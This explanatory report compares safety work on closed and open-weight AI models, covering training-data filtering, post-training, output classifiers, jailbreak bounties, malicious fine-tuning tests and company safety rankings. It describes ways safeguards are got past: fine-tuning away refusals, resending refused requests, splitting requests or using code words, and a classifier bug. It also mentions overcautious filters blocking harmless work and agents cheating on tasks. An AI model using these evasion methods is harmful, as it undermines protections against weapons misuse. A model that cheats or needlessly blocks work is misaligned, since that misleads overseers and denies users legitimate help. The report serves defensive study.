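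The researchers also had Claude rewrite the biology documents with false information and added these versions to the training data, expecting a misinformed model to be even safer than an ignorant one. Instead, the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, had no chat training, and were tested on exam questions rather than on helping with real work. Deep Ignorance is good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge durably, but it doesn't show how much protection the same filter would give in a model hundreds of times larger.

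### The filter behind gpt-oss

Details about commercial models are scarce, but OpenAI has published a few about gpt-oss. It reused filters from GPT-4o that cover CBRN material generally. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half.

To test whether the cut had worked, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so the test would measure only knowledge. The two models scored about the same on biology.

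This is less surprising than it sounds, because a fact that appears in many papers will probably survive when half of them are removed. The comparison covers only the halved datasets, so it does not show what the CBRN filters achieved. Casper and colleagues compare the result with Deep Ignorance and conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how a developer implements it. They add that model cards often omit how much data was filtered, which makes precise comparisons hard.

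The two OpenAI models in this test also do not fit the usual account of curation, because the open-weight one had the more heavily restricted biology data.

### Why missing knowledge matters more in a download

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work that compares fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. A little more fine-tuning can therefore reverse refusals. In OpenAI's worst-case tests before release, Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on ability tests.

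A closed developer can tolerate this weakness because it still has its guardrails, but an open-weight developer can't rely on guardrails after release. If the weights lack the knowledge, however, an attacker has to find suitable text and train the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding the text to be the main obstacle, because anyone equipped to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They note that even the WMDP datasets and tests, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make.

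Later work suggests that the obstacle may sometimes be much lower. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for models of up to about a billion parameters, then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of one book.

The two findings are compatible because the tests differ. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which takes little text, whereas exam questions require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller, so the unfiltered model's performance was easier to match. Still, 300 million tokens should not be taken as the standard amount of text needed to undo a filter.

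Glarou and Jaggi made filtered knowledge harder to restore by adding a step, at regular intervals during pretraining, that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general ability barely suffered. Their smallest model needed only three times as many, so the method might work even better in larger models. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the largest model was trained on.

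### What filtering can't do

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Circuit breaking suppressed this ability, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This limit of filtering matters more now that models routinely search the web. But a person who can find the material through a search tool could also read it directly, so the model may add little. O'Brien has since written on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

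Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on attitudes. Researchers who removed toxic text from pretraining data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help criminals requires no particular facts and can emerge from almost any text. A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than their unfiltered model did.

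In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem for filtering. Filtering may therefore help open-weight models least with such dual-use work, where the safety gap is widest.

Detectors make mistakes too. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled text could teach them dangerous skills. Rathi and Radford had some success with poor detectors by setting them to flag more text, but this discards more harmless material. Mistakes may also affect some cultures more than others. An English word list will miss most of the same material in Hindi, and a filter for offensive language may discard a minority's harmless slang. A developer trying to make a model safer could therefore make it less pluralistic.

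### From written objectives to trained behaviour

In post-training, developers first write down what they want from the model, then collect prompts that test for it and have the model produce several answers to each. People or other models judge the answers. The developers then discard unreliable or duplicate judgements and train the model on the rest.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people do the judging. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Developers use such rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

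*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts an 88% chance that a rater will prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. The main model then generates new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Many later projects instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

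This procedure gives each answer a single score, however much the raters disagreed about it. If 60% of them prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the blunt answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards it for everybody. This may be one reason models' survey answers become less varied after alignment training.

Constitutional methods, which Anthropic introduced, replace many of the human judgements with a written set of principles. A model revises or compares answers according to the principles, and the developer trains the model on the results. Claude's constitution draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Outsiders can read and object to such a document much more easily than a hundred thousand separate choices by raters, but they don't see how the judging model interprets the principles in each case.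 OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a related method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through the safety policy before answering.

Conventional refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to answer, which works badly when the same request could come from a student or a poisoner. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, instead rewards answers that are as helpful as the safety policy allows and penalises dangerous content, however innocent the request sounded. For example, a model asked about a hazardous chemical reaction might explain the hazard but leave out the quantities. This approach should help with models that, like GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, react mainly to how a user describes the request.

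### What developers disclose

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what developers have published about this process for three closed series (GPT, Claude and Gemini) and three open-weight ones (Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The survey looked for answers to ten questions:

1. Which objectives should the model meet?
2. Who chose them?
3. Which objective wins when two conflict?
4. How do annotators judge the answers?
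5. How does the developer hire, select and prepare annotators?
6. Where do the prompts come from?
7. Does the developer filter the judgements?
8. How many judgements did it collect?
9. How does it use them in training?
10. Has it published them?

Closed and open-weight models hardly differ in their objectives. All six series aim to be helpful, harmless and truthful, a formula from a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers, who chose it partly because it is "simple and memorable". Developers mostly set these objectives internally, and for half of the series there is no record in the documents of who decided.

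Few developers explain how they handle conflicts between objectives. OpenAI told its GPT-3.5 raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For Llama 2, Meta told the annotators who wrote example answers to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. These choices affect how often a model refuses, and users cannot see them in the finished product.

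The table gives Chalkidis's findings on the human judgements, mostly from each series' early models.

| Series | Kind | Who judged the answers | Number of judgements | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Closed | About 40 contractors, with demographics and guidelines | Covers about 50,000 prompts | No |
| Claude | Closed | US crowd workers, with demographics | About 160,000 comparisons | Yes, for an early model |
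| Gemini | Closed | Little detail | Not stated | No |
| Llama | Open-weight | Some detail on screening, no demographics | About 1.4 million comparisons | No |
| Gemma | Open-weight | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Qwen | Open-weight | Not stated | No clear figure | No |

Whether a developer releases its weights is a poor predictor of how much it discloses about data curation. OpenAI and Anthropic, both closed developers, explained their early work in detail, as did Meta. Google disclosed little about either its closed Gemini series or its open-weight Gemma series, though Gemma's documents partly rely on Gemini's. Developers tended to disclose less about later GPT, Claude and Llama models than about earlier ones. Chalkidis suspects commercial secrecy, but also notes that developers now write more about new capabilities and increasingly train on judgements and examples generated by other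 models.

The survey left out the French company Mistral because its documents barely discuss alignment, with only a sentence or so about the training method. Excluding one of the least forthcoming developers makes open-weight developers look more forthcoming as a group. But Chalkidis also left out OLMo, which publishes its training data, and that has the opposite effect. The survey also omits DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi, so Qwen is the only Chinese series it covers.

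Documents from 2026 continue the trend. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but that sentence gives no amounts and does not specify what the classifiers detect. The Claude Opus 5 card describes the training data in less than a page. Mozilla found that open-weight developers mostly withhold their data recipes too.

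### Do closed developers curate better?

It is often claimed that developers of closed models filter their training data more than developers of open-weight models do, but the public record doesn't show this. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier labs do some basic filtering for safety, and their examples include Google's open-weight Gemma and Meta's Llama as well as closed models. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements from the same companies and from Anthropic, and found that none of them gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or whether the filter worked. Neither paper cites filtering by a Chinese developer. This is the best support for the claim, because Chinese companies make most of the strong open-weight models, but those companies may filter without anyone having cited it.

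The closed companies' practice is almost as unclear. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on Deep Ignorance, told Fortune (2025) that they "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

When one model answers fewer dangerous questions than another, the cause could be a data filter, refusal training or an external classifier, so a model's behavior alone doesn't show whether its training data was filtered. To isolate the filter's effect, a researcher would have to remove the refusals from both models and test what they still know, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss and o4-mini. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model.

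Closed developers' reports on their own models suggest that the models retain a lot of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues write that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Reasoning ability and web access may explain part of this. But closed developers also have a reason to filter less, since they can keep useful knowledge in the model and rely on guardrails to control who gets it.

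A recent method would make that control more exact. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a single model that stores each kind of dangerous knowledge in its own removable module. A developer could switch the biology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, and could presumably also publish the weights without that module. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any production model.

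How much a company discloses about its post-training data is a poor guide to the data's quality, because a company can curate carefully in secret or fully document a bad process. OpenAI's and Anthropic's strong safety scores probably reflect good post-training data, among other things, but this is inferred from the results. Google's and xAI's uneven scores are a reason not to assume the same of closed developers in general.

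The record on differing views is even thinner. According to Chalkidis, writing in August 2025, none of the six projects had visibly built pluralistic methods or public participation into its regular training. The closest was an experiment involving Anthropic, in which about 1,000 members of the public, all adults in the United States, helped write a constitution. The model trained on it showed less social bias and engaged more with contentious topics than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

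## Guardrails outside the model

An open-weight developer could close part of the safety gap by training its models better, but it can't match protections that depend on keeping the weights private.

### One request through a closed service

Suppose someone asks Claude how to purify a restricted chemical and presents the question as coursework. Before the model answers, an input classifier, usually a smaller language model trained only for this task, scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the service blocks the request.

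If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because of its post-training. If the model begins to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. After every token, the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. The user might therefore get only two sentences of general chemistry.

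Some services pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Fable 5 did this with 8% to 9% of the tasks in an Artificial Analysis test. The article also mentions a medical physicist who found Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear".

The company can also watch accounts over time. A single question about purification could come from a student, but a series of questions covering each stage of making a weapon is more suspicious. If the company finds misuse, it can suspend the account. Spotting such a series requires records, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5's inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years after a rule violation. These records also give a hospital a reason to prefer a model it can download.

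After a failure, the company can retrain a classifier or change its threshold for every user at once. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filter after finding a safety problem, and says the filter has since blocked harmless coding tasks more often. Some failures come from the surrounding software. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its first classifiers, one reported attack seemed to defeat them completely, but it relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a response.

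### The same request through downloaded weights

If the same person sends the question to an open-weight model running without external guardrails, the only safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which fine-tuning can undo.

| Step | Bare download | What the operator can rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Missing | All of it, with an open classifier |
| Trained refusals | Present until someone removes them | Further safety training, if needed |
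| Output classifier | Missing | All of it, with an open classifier |
| Account monitoring | Missing | Monitoring of the operator's own users |
| Suspension | Missing | Suspension of the operator's own users |
| Repair | The developer can only publish a new version | Updates to the operator's own copy |

An operator can rebuild these steps to protect against misuse by its users, but nothing in the table protects against misuse by the operator. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 for its staff can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. A criminal who runs the same model will do none of this, and Z.ai can't force them to.

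Losing account monitoring matters because repeating a refused request often works. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some cyber tasks at first but complied after a few repeat attempts. According to 凤凰网科技, the average compliance rate in Arena's test of open-weight models rose from about 15% to 28.8% over five runs of the same request. A closed service can detect an account that keeps resending a refused request, but a model by itself has no record of earlier conversations.

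### How developers train and tune a classifier

Sharma and colleagues began with a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they call a constitution. It is separate from the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying certain chemicals. The list needs permitted topics because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry may treat all chemistry as dangerous.

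A model without safety training then wrote requests on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and had a model generate new attacks. They then added ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tuned Claude models on the collection to tell harmful text from harmless text. When a new threat appears, the developer can revise the list of topics and generate new examples.

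The developer also has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more attacks but blocks more innocent users. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, refusals of harmless requests in longer conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

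### What Constitutional Classifiers achieved

Anthropic's first guardrail prototype put robustness ahead of usefulness. An estimated 183 people spent a total of about 4,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a subject, for bounties of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports described a technique that got answers to all ten test questions about weapons of mass destruction, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for practical use.

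The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that automated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its own safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic also reports that one universal jailbreak was eventually found in a bug bounty programme.

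Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer on a sample of the attacks that people had written against the prototype:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and an input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Against Claude's trained refusals alone, attackers succeeded 86% of the time in the automated test and 14% in the human one, because the researchers chose the attacks differently. The automated test kept only attacks that work on a model with no safety training, while many of the human attacks fail even on such a model, probably because people had reworded their questions too heavily. Among attacks that do work on such a model, Claude's refusals stopped similar shares in the two tests: 14% in the automated test and about an eighth in the human one,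 where the success rate was 16% without safety training and 14% with it. In both tests, the classifiers then stopped roughly 95% of the remaining attacks.

These figures come from tests full of disguised requests, which are the hardest to catch with trained refusals. Refusals would account for much more of the protection if people simply asked for a weapon. The Claude models in these tests are also old, and newer ones may refuse more reliably.

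### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers checked requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It withstood attacks better but used 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers.

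To reduce the computation required, the team had a small classifier screen everything and send only suspicious conversations to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage then uses a little more computing time instead of causing a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers a model already computes while writing. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

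In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation. The table compares the versions the team tested, with computation scaled so that the original pair equals 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

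| Version | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest version saves a great deal of computation, but its gain in robustness is less certain. If it were as easy to break as the original pair, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in over 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

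Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The new design probably explains only a small part of that drop, because the rebuilt original pair refused just 0.073%. Most of the improvement seems to come from better tuning.

Probes could suit open-weight models too. They need access to a model's internal activity, which anyone running the weights has, unlike an ordinary customer of a closed service. An operator would still need good examples to train the probe.

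### A worked example of two layers

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model complies with 30% of harmful requests, and a classifier catches 90% of the requests that the model would have answered. The share that gets through is:

0.30 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.03, or 3%

If the classifier also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests, it blocks 10,000 out of every million. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false-alarm rate affects many people. If 1,000 harmful requests arrived alongside those million harmless ones, the model would answer 300 of them without the classifier. The classifier would stop 270 of those answers, so the service would block about 37 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would cut the number of blocked harmless requests from 10,000 to 500.

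The 3% estimate may be too low if the classifier's 90% catch rate was measured on harmful requests in general. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, such a classifier misses 100. If its errors are unrelated to the model's, about 30 of those 100 will be among the 300 that the model answers, which gives 3%. But a well-disguised request may get past both. If 80 of the classifier's 100 misses are among the model's 300, 8% get through. In the worst case all 100 are, and 10% get through.

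Attackers make such overlap more likely because they keep looking for requests that defeat both layers. Developers can reduce it by combining safeguards that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers ranked attacks more similarly than a probe and a classifier did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

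Anthropic's automated test avoids this problem. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added, so the classifiers missed about 5% of the requests that the model would have answered. This figure applies only to the attacks in the test, and new attacks aimed at the classifiers could succeed more often.

### Classifiers that an operator can add

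Several companies publish classifiers that anyone can run alongside an open-weight model. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compares a number of them, including four of the best known. The accuracy column gives the average F1 score on text benchmarks, as reported by The Decoder.

| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy | What it checks | Can the operator write the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
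| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 69.1% | Text and images | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 84.9% | Text | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 84.0% | Text | No |
| Mistral's Shieldstral | 3 billion | 84.9% | Text and images | Yes |

Mistral makes Shieldstral and ran these tests, so the small differences at the top shouldn't decide a purchase. The 15-point gap between Llama Guard 4 and the other three is harder to explain by the choice of benchmarks alone, though an independent test should confirm it. MLCommons gave two Mistral models a higher grade with a filter, which supports using filters in general but doesn't show which of these four is best.

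Operators also can't tell from an F1 score how often a classifier will flag their users' harmless requests. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of the harmful texts in a test, and 85% of its alarms are correct. Its F1 score is 85%. If the test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the classifier wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones. The rate on real traffic would probably be much lower because benchmarks often include deliberately difficult cases. Operators need to measure false alarms on their own users' requests before they choose a threshold.

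Being able to write the rules helps when a general-purpose rule doesn't fit. Text that is suitable for a cybersecurity tool may be harmful on a mental-health site. Shieldstral's operator asks a yes-or-no question in plain language, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the model returns a score *s* based on its internal scores *z* for the two possible answers:

*s* = e^(*z*_yes) / (e^(*z*_yes) + e^(*z*_no))

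If *z*_yes is one point higher than *z*_no, *s* is about 0.73. A service with a threshold of 0.5 would block the text, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would allow it.

Calvi and colleagues used pairs of similar texts to test how well classifiers follow unfamiliar rules. In one pair, the first text describes physical violence and the second describes a kidnapping. A classifier with a rule against violence should flag only the first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The result is a little more credible because Shieldstral, which scored lower, is Mistral's own model.

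Eleven of the comparison's 13 text benchmarks are only in English, while the other two cover 17 and 28 languages. The average of about 85% may therefore not apply to the users of an operator in Kenya or Indonesia. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) lists multilingual coverage and longer documents among what the company is still improving.

The computing power a classifier needs depends on its size and how much text it writes. Shieldstral fits on a single 16 GB graphics processor and needs to produce only one token per check. OpenAI's classifier writes out its reasoning before it answers, which helps with unfamiliar rules but takes more computing on every check. Shieldstral's licence lets companies use it freely, but Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says the company offers no hosted version, so the operator must run the classifier too.

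### How much closed services differ

Keeping a model closed makes strong guardrails possible, but some companies build much weaker ones than others. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four closed services under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a technique that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests on a given subject.

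| Model | Estimated cost to defeat its safeguards |
|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000, with no such technique found |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000, with no such technique found |

The highest figure is more than 240 times the lowest. FAR.AI found that every weakness was of a known type that other companies already defend against, so differences in engineering and investment probably explain much of the spread.

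These figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might find one more easily. FAR.AI also counts refusal training as a safeguard, so its figures apply to whole services and don't show which layer failed.

Two other testers also found large differences. Cisco tested 15 closed models and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its rate by about 45 percentage points, so a setting that users may never see can considerably change how safe a service is. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

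### How much of the gap belongs to the service

Anthropic's chemical-weapons test puts a rough limit on how much of the gap between Claude and an open-weight model trained refusals could explain in that case. Every attack in the test worked on a model without safety training, so an open-weight model could at worst fail on all of them. Claude with its classifiers failed on 4.4%, so the gap could be at most 95.6 points. Claude's trained refusals account for 14 of those points and its classifiers for the other 81.6. If the open-weight model refused some of the attacks, training would account for fewer than 14 points.

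That split applies to disguised requests on a subject that the classifiers cover. *RefusalBench* suggests the same for biology. Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the service from refusals by the model, which could show whether this holds for more models.

Training matters much more for subjects that no outside classifier covers. It probably explains most of the twelvefold spread in compliance among Arena's open-weight models, and most of the differences in how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Open-weight developers could close much of the gap on such tasks by training their models better. On weapons, the best closed services would probably keep a large advantage even over an equally well-trained open-weight model, because attackers can run that model without classifiers.

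## How much work developers put into safety, and why it differs

Developers differ greatly in how much work they put into training a model well and building strong guardrails. Outsiders can't measure that work directly, but they can observe signs of it, such as safety staff, published policies, tests before release, access for outside testers, and what the company does when something goes wrong.

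### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also surveyed the companies, and five of the nine answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai).

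Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, so a company's grade didn't depend on how the others did. The experts graded only domains they knew well and decided how much to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. On its scale, a C is worth 2 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Main practice | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
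|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Mainly closed | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Mainly closed | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Both | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | Mainly open-weight | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | Both | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | Mainly closed | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Mainly open-weight | 0.33 | F | F | F |

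The three leaders are all mainly closed developers, which supports the common view that closed developers work harder on safety, but xAI is also mainly closed and it failed. Since the previous edition, xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh and Meta has risen from sixth to fourth, so a company's effort can change quickly.

### Staff, tests and policies

The survey asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Z.ai reported more than ten, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no headcounts. Spending is just as hard to compare. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to follow within a year. That money also supports outside work, and the figures do not measure what OpenAI spends on making its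 own models safe.

Companies differ most clearly in their tests for dangerous abilities. The institute checked what each had published about its flagship model in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. Anthropic and Google reported tests in all five. OpenAI and Meta covered everything except manipulation, and xAI covered everything except automated AI research. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported none. Z.ai published a cybersecurity score for GLM-5, but presented it as evidence of the model's skill rather than its risk.

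Even the leaders' testing had gaps. None ran a controlled trial of how much the graded model helps people cause harm. OpenAI gave outside testers a version trained without refusals, but the testers finished after many OpenAI staff had started using the model. Google pays its outside testers and says the payments don't depend on their conclusions.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a policy describing which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. The other four companies, all of which release open weights, had not. But a framework is only a plan, and the institute's reviewers found that xAI's has no procedure linking a crossed ability threshold to a release decision, and that OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally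 if a model became too dangerous.

Z.ai reported more emergency preparation than its low score suggests. It said it had held a live drill and tested whether it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Such a rollback would protect people who use Z.ai's own service, but not those running downloaded copies.

### What an index of documents can't show

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work. For example, DeepSeek might test its models for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. The institute also can't check most of what companies report about themselves, and it has no good way to measure safety culture.

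Some indicators give credit for a company's public positions. Of the ten on information sharing, one records whether the company answered the institute's survey and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could do neither and still test its models thoroughly. Small differences between scores, such as the 0.01 points separating Z.ai from Alibaba, mean little.

Comparing countries is also difficult because American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, sometimes before these take effect. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to make the grading fairer. Its selection of companies also leaves out several important open-weight developers, including Moonshot, Nvidia and Thinking Machines.

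### Who reports safety benchmarks

Closed developers do less well at publishing safety results that outsiders can compare. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for AI (HAI), looked at seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Almost all the developers reported results on common tests of ability, but most results were missing for common tests of safety, fairness and related qualities. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of these tests, and only GPT-5.2 had a result for StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks.

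This is consistent with the safety index. Closed developers publish long reports on tests they designed themselves. Readers can learn a lot about one model from these reports but can't easily compare it with another company's model. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on a separate index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Chalkidis noticed that companies also disclose less about post-training than they used to.

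Open-weight developers report even less about the risks specific to open weights. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The developers of six said they curated data for safety, although some meant data for later training rather than pretraining. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tests of what happens when someone deliberately alters the model. None of the developers reported training a model to resist alteration or releasing it in stages. They may have done some of this without reporting it.

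Practice has improved a little since then. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had fine-tuned its latest model to look for deception and dangerous autonomy, but not for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer needs to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, using what Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning, which means training the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems.

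The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The researchers write that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The results supported the release because even the altered model seemed to fall short of the level OpenAI considers seriously dangerous, and because attackers could already download models that were nearly as useful to them. The first argument depends on how good OpenAI's team was at attacking its own model, and future attackers will have more time and better methods. The second becomes less reassuring each time a developer uses it, because if every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each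 release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about successive releases.

Even so, gpt-oss shows that developers can do a lot of safety work on an open-weight model. OpenAI did more testing with fine-tuning for dangerous tasks on gpt-oss than on its closed models. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had not fine-tuned GPT-5.5 in this way because it was not releasing the weights and considered tests on a version without refusals sufficient.

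### Does effort predict behaviour?

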